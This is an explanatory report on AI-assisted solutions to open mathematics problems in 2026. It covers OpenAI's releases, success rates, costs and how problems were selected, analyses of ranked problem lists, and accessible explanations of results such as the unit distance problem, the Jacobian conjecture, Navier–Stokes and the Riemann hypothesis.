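Ehrhart's conjecture dates from 1964 and Connes's from around 1980. The general bound on sphere packing had stood since 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). Some of the ten results are only partial solutions, since those on sphere packing, codes and arithmetic circuits improve bounds without finding the exact values.

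The quantum result built on more recent work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalled that he had proved a weaker version in 2016 but left the exponential version open. He had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month before the announcement and made little progress. Astra's proof continued from where his paper ended, using techniques that he thought specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. Yuen had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture before AI disproved it, but he cared deeply about several of the August problems.

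### Failures and cost in August

OpenAI estimated that the tokens for all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each result, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

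The number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour in his blog post *OpenAI, updated* (2026) that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. He didn't know how reliable the source was, but the number was in the range he expected. If the rumour is right, the success rate was 2%, or higher if OpenAI had other solutions that it did not announce. If each failure also cost as much as the average success, all the attempts together cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per announced result.

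The results also came partly from somebody deciding to try. According to thezvi, Levent Alpöge solved five of the ten within a day with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. At least half of the August results were therefore possible with another company's existing model. This doesn't measure Fable's success rate on open problems, because Alpöge knew that each problem had a solution an AI system could find, and the list left out any problem that Fable could solve but Astra couldn't. Alpöge is also unusually good at this work. Calegari wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's record came from skill and how much came from better models and more computing power.

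### The 372 results of October

The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The group for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient approximation, includes separate papers on related problems such as Max-Cut and Vertex Cover.

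OpenAI says the results either resolve the 372 problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so "solved 372 problems" would overstate the result. Leech and colleagues give the percentages in the second column below, and the other two columns are derived from them.

| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 |
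|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 10% | 37 | 0.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 | 3.9% |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 | 2.0% |

The last two rows overlap with the first three. The success rate is 9.3% if any substantial progress counts and 5.9% if only full solutions count.

Only about a fifth of the results in the release are counterexamples, so most needed a general argument. Refutations were more common in Jin and colleagues' survey of papers, at 181 of 510 resolved problems (35%), although refutations and counterexamples aren't exactly the same category.

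Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same on average, 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most important in the release, did not follow the standard procedure, so these averages are a poor guide to its cost.

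### How OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems

OpenAI attempted the problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), but how it selected them is unknown. The group theorist Henry Wilton objected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, that any serious scientific discussion of the tools requires knowing how OpenAI selected problems and how often it failed. OpenAI did publish the total number of problems it attempted, which it had not done in August, but the total doesn't show whether the failures were mostly on famous problems or obscure ones.

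The same gap makes it hard to interpret a drop in the success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, without explaining the difference. A harder list could account for all of it. Suppose a model solves 45% of the more accessible problems and 5% of the rest. On a list in which only a tenth of the problems are accessible, its overall rate is

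0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 5% = 9%

so the rate can fall from 45% to 9% with no change in the model. A smaller budget per problem or a stricter definition of success could have the same effect. The two percentages are therefore not evidence that the model got worse, or that it does badly on important problems.

### Withdrawals and repairs

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, and considered this normal for research at this level.

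Those 17 cases are 2.4% of the 722 papers, but that is only a lower limit on the error rate, since nobody could have read most of the papers carefully in four days. According to the repository's introduction, "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Many of the papers also depend on one another, so an error in one can affect others. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, so the share of papers with them may have risen since.

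OpenAI changed its approach later that month. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, it passed three more results to expert "shepherds" for completion before announcing them on 26 October. One of the announced results was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain computations must be.

### From Hilbert's tenth problem to a board game

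Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is near the top of the October release. The problem is to determine whether an algorithm exists that can correctly decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers.

The obvious way to extend that answer to fractions is to find an equation containing x and some other unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Adding such an equation for each unknown would turn any question about whole numbers into a question about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then work for whole numbers too, which is impossible. But nobody could find such an equation. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof avoids the need for one.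 The proof depends on two other new results in the release, about elliptic curves and modularity, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. An error in either result could invalidate the proof.

A new algorithm for the subset sum problem is a reasonable example from the middle of the range. The problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a given target. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps. A method from 1974 splits the numbers into two halves, lists the sums that each half can produce, and searches for a matching pair, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Specialists in algorithms had long wanted to get the exponent below n/2, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 0.49n. For 100 numbers, that means about 2⁴⁹ steps instead of 2⁵⁰, so the gain is only of theoretical interest.

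A minor result concerns a variant of tic-tac-toe in which one player, Maker, tries to occupy squares that form Snaky, a snake-like shape made of six squares, while the other player tries to prevent it. The paper shows that Maker can succeed in 21 moves. This result settles an old puzzle, but little other mathematics depends on it.

These examples differ in theoretical importance, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expected some of the ideas to lead to applications once people understood them.

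### Specialists' reviews of their own fields

The best evidence about the range of significance comes from people who already knew the problems. In group theory, the solved problems were very important. Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, with the notable exception of the Whitehead conjecture. Wilton named three problems he cared a lot about and said there were at least ten more. He had not yet studied the proofs, found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and expected checking and digesting them to take months. Wu also noticed that some mathematicians were calling the solved problems in their own fields unimportant, so the group theorists' verdict may not hold in other fields.

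Roman Sauer, who could also judge originality, recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions deeply creative. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from the study of dynamical systems. Only a few papers had used it in this way.

Calegari wrote a digest of the number theory results two days after the release. According to Leech and colleagues, he called the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues also assessed selected results themselves, rating significance separately from originality, practical use and whether a Lean proof existed. They rated the same result as unprecedented in significance but gave it a more modest rating for originality because the paper described its contribution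 as making two existing methods compatible.

Fortnow covered theoretical computer science and combinatorics and marked which results had Lean proofs, but did not grade their importance. Two combinatorics entries continue work from earlier trials. One states that van der Waerden numbers grow faster than any exponential, which would answer the main question of Erdős problem 138. The other states that five colours are too few to colour the plane in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which would leave six and seven as the possible answers.

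The results on the list are not mainly in combinatorics, which accounts for only 37 of the 372 groups, or 10%. That is about the field's share of all mathematics papers, but well below its 23% share of the papers with substantive AI use in Jin and colleagues' survey. The October release was therefore much less concentrated in combinatorics than earlier AI work. OpenAI's success rate may still have been higher in combinatorics than in other fields, but this is unknown because OpenAI has not broken down the 4,000 attempts by field.

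### What outsiders can learn about rates

Outsiders can't calculate AI's success rate on important problems unless they know which ones the company tried, but unreported failures don't weaken the evidence that AI can solve a particular one.

A list that someone else drew up in advance can partly fill this gap. Bloom chose his 68 significant Erdős conjectures in August, before the October release. OpenAI can't have tried more than 68 of them, so dividing the number it solved by 68 gives a minimum success rate on those it tried. Suppose ten of the 17 that Epoch AI listed as solved by late October came from OpenAI's release (ten is a hypothetical figure). OpenAI's success rate would be at least about 15%, well above the 9% for the release as a whole. The calculation doesn't show how many attempts OpenAI made per problem or how much the failures cost.

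Only an outside trial can settle those questions independently, but outsiders could not run one at the time because the public could not yet use the models behind both releases.

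## Progress on lists of problems ranked for importance

OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems behind its October release, so the release is a poor guide to how AI does on problems that other people consider important. One alternative is to take a list that somebody drew up or ranked without regard to what AI can do, count how many of its problems have been solved, and compare the recent pace with the earlier one. The list needs to be fixed first because, as Tao pointed out, anyone can generate open problems at will. A company can't pad a fixed list with easy questions, and the problems AI fails to solve remain listed as open. The method doesn't show how many attempts a solution took or what it cost.

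### Five lists from before the AI wave

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined progress on five lists of mathematical problems in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published on 14 August 2026. David Hilbert presented 23 problems in 1900, in 1998 Steve Smale proposed 18 for the next century, and the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Ben Green's 100 open problems, which he has circulated since 2018, come mostly from number theory and combinatorics. The Open Problems Project collects 78 problems in computational geometry, many of which ask for a faster algorithm.

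| List | Entries as METR counted them | Solved by mid-August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Smale | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Clay Institute | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Open Problems Project | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Green | 101 | 15, and half of another | 1, and half of another |

Some totals exceed the number of problems because METR split problems with several parts. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warned that mistakes probably remained despite their checks.

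Before 2026, progress was slow on every list. Nobody had completed an entry on Hilbert's list since 1998, when Thomas Hales finished a computer-assisted proof about packing balls. The Clay list had one solution, Perelman's. Thirteen of the Open Problems Project's 17 solutions came by 2010, and the other four came in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. Progress was fastest on Green's list, with 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year.

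METR found three solutions from 2026 that involved AI. One was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Smale's list. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered Green's Problem 44, about sieves, procedures that strike out whole numbers according to their remainders. OpenAI's Astra constructed a non-sofic group, which answered half of Green's Problem 100. METR called these solutions weak evidence of acceleration.

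A rough calculation with Green's list supports that verdict. The old rate would produce about 1.2 solutions between the start of January and mid-August. There were three, counting the half as one and including a solution to Problem 90 that METR did not attribute to AI. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, a period of that length would have three or more about 11% of the time, so the increase could easily have been luck.

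There are far more Erdős problems, but their solutions are hard to date. METR used the year of the paper that Bloom's site cites, although Bloom had warned against this. The resulting series rises in 2026, when AI solutions became common, but it also rises in 2024. METR had no good explanation for the 2024 rise and couldn't tell whether AI had contributed to it. Without a steady baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 2026 increase is due to AI.

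### The same lists in December

The Riemann hypothesis is on three of the five lists, as the first of Smale's problems, part of Hilbert's eighth, and one of the Clay Institute's seven. The November proof raises Smale's total to at least six, and Hilbert's to 13 if the hypothesis is counted as a separate entry. Adding the lists' totals together would count this result three times.

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports claimed solutions to two problems on the Clay list during the year, including the Riemann hypothesis, both found with the help of AI. Counting both would bring the number solved to three of seven. The Clay institute has yet to decide who, if anyone, gets the million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* (2026).

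METR had called the Clay list too sparse to show a trend, which was reasonable in August. But a sparse list can provide strong evidence if several of its problems are solved in quick succession. One solution in about 26 years suggests a rate of roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year is about one in 1,400. A rate estimated from one event could be badly off, but even if the true rate had been three times as high, the chance would be below 1%.

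Counts of completed entries also miss partial progress, and the October release contained a lot of it. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes two groups of papers on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Clay problems. Multiplying one side of an elliptic curve's equation by different constants gives infinitely many "quadratic twists" of the curve. Together the papers prove the conjecture's full formula for almost all twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. "Almost all" permits infinitely many exceptions, so the problem stays open and the Clay total doesn't change. Neither group of papers had a Lean proof at the time of the release.

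These lists can miss major partial results, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. On 7 October, they would have shown no progress on it, although OpenAI had just released the partial result that Calegari considered so strong. The number theorist Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts he had thought of that result as "complete science fiction". The full proof came six weeks later.

The November proof doesn't affect Green's list or the Open Problems Project. Any problems on those two lists that OpenAI solved in October would add to METR's totals.

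### The hundred most-discussed problems

The famous lists contain too few problems, chosen by too few people, to represent mathematics as a whole. For a broader measure, djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then checked which had been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

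These 32 problems include some that people solved with AI help. djbinder introduces the analysis by describing recent solutions as coming "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", and gives Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis as the leading example. The count is therefore better evidence of how fast mathematicians and AI systems together are settling well-known questions than of what AI can do alone.

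The number of mentions partly reflects a problem's importance, because a problem that much other work depends on will appear in many papers. But papers also mention a problem because it is old or famous, like the Collatz conjecture, or because it makes a good opening example. Mentions are also easier to count when a problem has a distinctive name than when each author describes it differently.

The size of a field also affects how often its problems are mentioned. A central problem in a small field may get fewer mentions than a minor one in a large field. AI has been changing the sizes of fields. METR found that monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. If a ranking includes recent papers, combinatorics problems can rise in it without becoming more important.

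These biases affect which problems make the top 100, but most would not create a sudden increase in solutions. Fame and field size also influenced the ranking of problems solved in the 1990s. Timing is a more serious concern. A celebrated solution prompts a burst of papers that mention the problem, so a ranking that includes those papers would favour recently solved problems. A problem solved in 1995 also had less time to accumulate mentions in the modern literature, so the ranking could omit it and make past progress look slower than it was.

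Even a large correction would leave a big increase. If such effects account for half of the 32, the remaining 16 would still be four times the record for a full year, in half the time. Partial results may also inflate the count. Only 63% of the October release consisted of full solutions, and if the same were true of the 32, about 20 would remain.

Many of the best-known problems are still open. By djbinder's figures, fewer than 64 of the top 100 were resolved between 1992 and early December 2026, including the 32 resolved in the last six months of that period. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, had predicted in August that about 99% of current mathematical questions would have complete solutions by the end of 2026.

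### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

All three AI-assisted solutions in METR's study were negative answers. Two of them, on the Jacobian conjecture and on sofic groups, each produced an object that people had tried and failed to find. These results made it reasonable in August to suspect that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples and would do worse on important conjectures that are true.

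On the 300 most-discussed problems, AI does not rely on counterexamples any more than people do. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on these problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

The difference between a fifth and a quarter is probably too small to show that AI relies on them less. If the AI share came from 50 results, for example, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 33%, which includes the human figure. The problems left for AI may also differ from those that people solved earlier.

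Leech and colleagues put the share in the October release at 21%, very close to djbinder's figure. 机器之心 searched the abstracts for words meaning "disproof" or "counterexample" and found only about 50 groups, or 13%. A rough keyword search can easily miss refutations phrased differently. For example, one title in Fortnow's selection is "Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine".

Refutations were more common in Jin and colleagues' survey (35%), perhaps partly because it included many minor conjectures. Experts test a famous conjecture in many ways, so a false one tends to be refuted early. A conjecture that one person proposed in one paper has had much less testing, so it is more likely to be false and to have a simple counterexample.

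### A ranking made by language models

Mentions are only an indirect sign of importance. ProofAtlas instead uses language models to judge it. The models compare problems in pairs, considering how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how far its influence reaches, how famous it is and whether it has scientific or practical uses. A statistical model then combines these judgements into a ranking, giving full weight to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.95 to GLM and 0.90 to DeepSeek. The current pool has 1,273 problems, and the site publishes the top 500.

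Leech and colleagues report that the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them would be 18%, about twice the 9.3% for the release as a whole.

The gap may not mean that AI does better on important problems. ProofAtlas sometimes ranks a problem and a part of it separately, so a single proof can account for several entries, and some of the 90 may be solutions to special cases. OpenAI may also have devoted more resources to famous problems, as it apparently did with the Riemann hypothesis. But even if only 45 of the 90 count, the success rate would be at least 9%, about the same as for the whole release. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI succeeds mainly on the long tail.

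Most of the 90 problems are outside combinatorics, where much of the earlier AI work was concentrated. Only 34 of the 500 problems on the list are in combinatorics and discrete geometry, so at least 56 of the 90 come from other fields. The largest subjects on the list are number theory and arithmetic geometry, with 117 problems, and geometry and topology, with 73.

The main worry is that the models that ranked the problems resemble the model that solved them. Language models learn from much the same papers and websites. They may rate a problem highly because people have written a lot about it, and the same writing may help a model solve it. An important problem with little written about it would then rank too low and be harder for AI to solve. Averaging the ratings from several companies' models doesn't remove a bias they all share. ProofAtlas also runs AI agents on open problems, so its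 choice of candidates may favour problems that suit those agents.

ProofAtlas states that the ranking is not an expert consensus, and nearby ranks can be uncertain. Hindsight is less of a concern because the edition evidently did not take OpenAI's 372 results into account. It is dated 6 October, the day of the release, and marks only six problems as having a claimed solution under review. Expert opinion also supports at least the top of the range, since Leech and colleagues judged three or more of the October results worthy of a Fields medal.

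### Bloom's most important Erdős problems

In April 2026, Bloom posted his own list of the ten most important Erdős problems. The list avoids the shared biases of language models because Bloom, a mathematician who knows the collection well, chose the problems himself. On 20 May, OpenAI announced its counterexample to one of the ten, the unit distance conjecture.

METR describes the list but thought it unsuitable for measuring progress, because some entries combine several problems and others already had answers but pointed to interesting areas. "One in ten" is therefore not a meaningful success rate. The list does show that Bloom considered the unit distance conjecture important before he could know that an AI system would refute it, so the publicity can't have influenced his judgment.

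His later selection of 68 conjectures is much better suited to counting, but it leaves out the unit distance conjecture, which AI had already settled.

### How the answer changed in four months

As late as 3 August, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems. METR gave its verdict of weak evidence eleven days later, and djbinder published a count of 32 in early December. AI progress and the choice of lists each explain much of the difference.

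djbinder's six-month period began around early June, so it overlaps with roughly the last ten weeks of METR's. During those weeks, AI settled the cycle double cover conjecture and Connes's rigidity conjecture, which METR didn't count because neither was on its five lists. A broader list would probably have shown a clearer acceleration by August. But even by December, AI had solved only five problems on METR's lists, the original three plus the Riemann hypothesis and the other Clay problem.

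Much of the later evidence comes from results that did not exist when METR wrote. The October release alone included results on 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems. It also included a faster method for multiplying matrices, a problem on which METR had found no acceleration and no AI contribution to the theoretical record.

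## The most important problems solved so far

The claim that AI can now solve central problems rests on a few results from May to December 2026. These results vary widely in how much mathematics they required and how much of it people contributed.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs, but he found that a finer grid can give more. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², any point well inside a large unit grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes one unit raises the count to nearly 8n. Using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways raises it further, to about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could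 do essentially better.

He also had a simple upper limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the fact that two circles of radius one cross at most twice. If we call two points neighbours when they are one unit apart, then any two points have at most two neighbours in common. If each of the n points has d neighbours, there are about nd²/2 ways to pick a point and two of its neighbours, and each of the roughly n²/2 pairs can turn up at most twice. So nd²/2 is at most about n², which makes d at most about √(2n) and the number of unit distances at most of order n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, and nobody lowered it further in the next four decades. Specialists cared about the problem largely because methods for counting how often lines and circles meet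 developed around questions like it.

OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model instead used number systems of higher and higher degree, because these can contain many more numbers of absolute value 1 to serve as steps between points. The advantage disappears if the system's integers are spread too thinly, which number theorists measure by the root discriminant. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown that there are endless towers of number systems in which the degree keeps growing while the root discriminant stays the same, and the construction uses those towers.

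So the main ingredient was over sixty years old, and the new idea was to apply it to points in a plane. The Lean versions support this reading. One has 1.2 million lines, while the one that *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes has only 14,831 because it assumes two published results, one from Golod and Shafarevich and one from Shafarevich.

Gowers said he would have accepted this autonomous proof for the *Annals*. According to Quanta Magazine, he added that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close to that". Alon and colleagues then simplified and somewhat generalised the argument, and one of them, Will Sawin, followed it with *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The counterexample did not determine the true growth rate.

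### The cycle double cover conjecture

In the network formed by the edges of a cube, the borders of the six faces are loops, and each edge lies on exactly two of them. The cycle double cover conjecture says that every network that stays connected when any one edge is removed has a collection of loops with this property. This is obvious for networks that can be drawn without crossings, because the borders of the regions cover each edge twice. For the others, it was one of the main open questions in graph theory from the 1970s, when George Szekeres and Paul Seymour posed it independently. In 1983 Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger proved that loops can always cover every edge exactly four times, but nobody could reduce the number to two.

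GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of July 2026 seems to be short. The software behind *Beyond the Library* used 5,713 lines of Lean for the manuscript's full argument, less than 40% of what it used for the unit distance proof. In both cases it took some earlier results as given. Line counts are a crude measure of depth, but this looks like a proof that specialists could read easily, even though they had failed to find it for half a century.

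### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. Some of these maps can be undone by another polynomial map. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the one that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or squeezes area or volume near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map with the same nonzero determinant everywhere must be reversible as a whole.

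The question is basic to algebraic geometry because it concerns when information about every small region determines what happens globally. Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed in 1982 that proving the conjecture for polynomials of degree 3 in every dimension would prove it in full. In two dimensions, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh ruled out counterexamples up to degree 100. The conjecture was also notorious for false proofs.

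The counterexample that an Anthropic employee found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 is in three dimensions, so it consists of three polynomials in three variables. To check it, one computes the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same point. Every counterexample has such a pair, because a polynomial map from complex space to itself with a constant determinant has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two different points to the same point.

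Finding a counterexample is much harder. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables, for example, have 360 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant term must be zero. That makes 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, and every solution anyone had written down in 87 years was a reversible map. A blind search is hopeless, so a person or an AI has to guess a useful structure first.

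The counterexample also works in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Combined with an earlier result in algebra, it disproves a related conjecture of Jacques Dixmier for the algebra of differential operators in three variables. It does not settle Keller's question in two dimensions, the focus of much of the earlier work.

The person did more here than in the unit distance result, at least in picking the problem and directing the model. The problem was also less central than its fame suggests. Many algebraists had tried to solve it, but far fewer results depended on it being true than depend on the Riemann hypothesis.

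### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid such as water flows. The Clay Institute's problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The answer matters mostly to theory. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that computer simulation of fluids was already a mature subject, and that neither answer would radically change how people model the weather.

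The September result involves several theorems, although newspapers often described it as a solution to the problem. The theorems differ in whether the fluid has viscosity (the Euler equations are the version without it) and whether an outside force acts on the fluid.

| Date in 2026 | Equations | Outside force | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 September | Euler and some related equations | Smooth | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
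| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI's model |
| 20 November | Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with AI |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |

All four results have Lean proofs and show that flows can blow up. The second satisfies the wording of the prize problem, but only the fourth answers the question most people had in mind.

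The first result extended an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The approach is to add a small, rapidly varying ripple to a flow, let the flow amplify the ripple until it takes over, then add a still finer ripple, and so on. Tao explained that earlier work of this kind had needed a rough force, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster reached a smooth one with significant AI input. The November proof for Navier–Stokes followed a different plan that specialists had also thought might work. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof finds a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. He thought the proof needed more work before it would be properly written.

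OpenAI's written proof has a different defect, which is that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this in a paper summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is right.

The dispute over credit began on the day of the announcement. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof, and Tao wrote that outside events had forced them to release their results far earlier than planned. Williams reported that OpenAI drew criticism for allegedly bullying them, and still described this as an allegation in late November. De Toffoli and Duede noted in *After Math* (2026) that people were also arguing about how much of the result was due to humans rather than machines. The stronger theorem of November is due to Alpöge and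 Buckmaster, but that doesn't settle how to divide credit for the September result.

### Local smoothing, restriction and Kakeya

Waves that start far apart can arrive at one place at the same moment and pile up into a brief peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured how much smoother a wave is on average over time than at its worst instant. Analysts measure the size of a wave with an exponent p, and a larger p gives more weight to high peaks. Roughly, Sogge conjectured that in d dimensions, averaging over time makes the wave smoother by almost 1/p of a derivative when p is at least 2d/(d − 1). In two dimensions, the gain is nearly a quarter of a derivative at p = 4.

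Specialists cared about the conjecture because three others follow from it in sequence. The first is the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which concerns how to rebuild a function from its frequencies. In 1999 Tao proved that Bochner–Riesz implies Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, about which functions have frequencies that can be sensibly examined on a curved surface alone. The restriction conjecture in turn implies the Kakeya conjecture.

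The Kakeya conjecture is the easiest to state. It concerns sets that contain a needle of length one in every direction. Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that such a set can have zero area in the plane, or zero volume in space. The conjecture is that it still has full dimension, so in space, for example, it can't be as thin as a surface. It is connected to waves because a wave can be broken into packets that travel along thin tubes. If tubes in all directions could squeeze into too little space, the packets would overlap too much and the wave would be rougher than Sogge's conjecture allows.

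Mathematicians had already proved low-dimensional cases of the conjectures at both ends of the chain. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in a 2020 paper, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, to great acclaim. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the proof was formalized in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

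The proof settled all the conjectures in the chain by proving the strongest one. Only one day separated the informal proof from the Lean version, so people had little time to repair the argument. The result is probably the best counterexample to the view that AI succeeds only where people haven't tried. Some of the best analysts in the world had spent decades on these questions and were making progress, and they had good reason to think that the full conjecture was far off.

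### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum has no value. Riemann discovered that its zeros control how much the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate. A zero with real part β produces deviations of about x^β. Apart from the trivial zeros at the negative even numbers, the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1 and lie symmetrically about ½. The deviations are therefore smallest if all these nontrivial zeros have real part ½, as Riemann proposed.

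According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), hundreds of results depended on the hypothesis, and the November proof confirmed them all. Before then, G. H. Hardy had proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Atle Selberg later proved that a positive proportion do, and computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros. But nobody could rule out a zero with real part 0.999, or any other fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

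OpenAI's October release changed that with a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. For that range, the proof limits the deviation to about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹² (both figures ignore smaller factors). Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a proof in that release would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for a human, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

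Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof with Claude covered the full Riemann hypothesis. It also covered the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions that track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) splits the proof into an arithmetic part and an analytic part. The arithmetic part shows that certain weighted sums over primes are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small positive ε, at every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. The analytic part shows that a zero with real part above ½ would make the sums exceed this limit somewhere in such a range. So there is no such zero, and by symmetry there is none with real part below ½.

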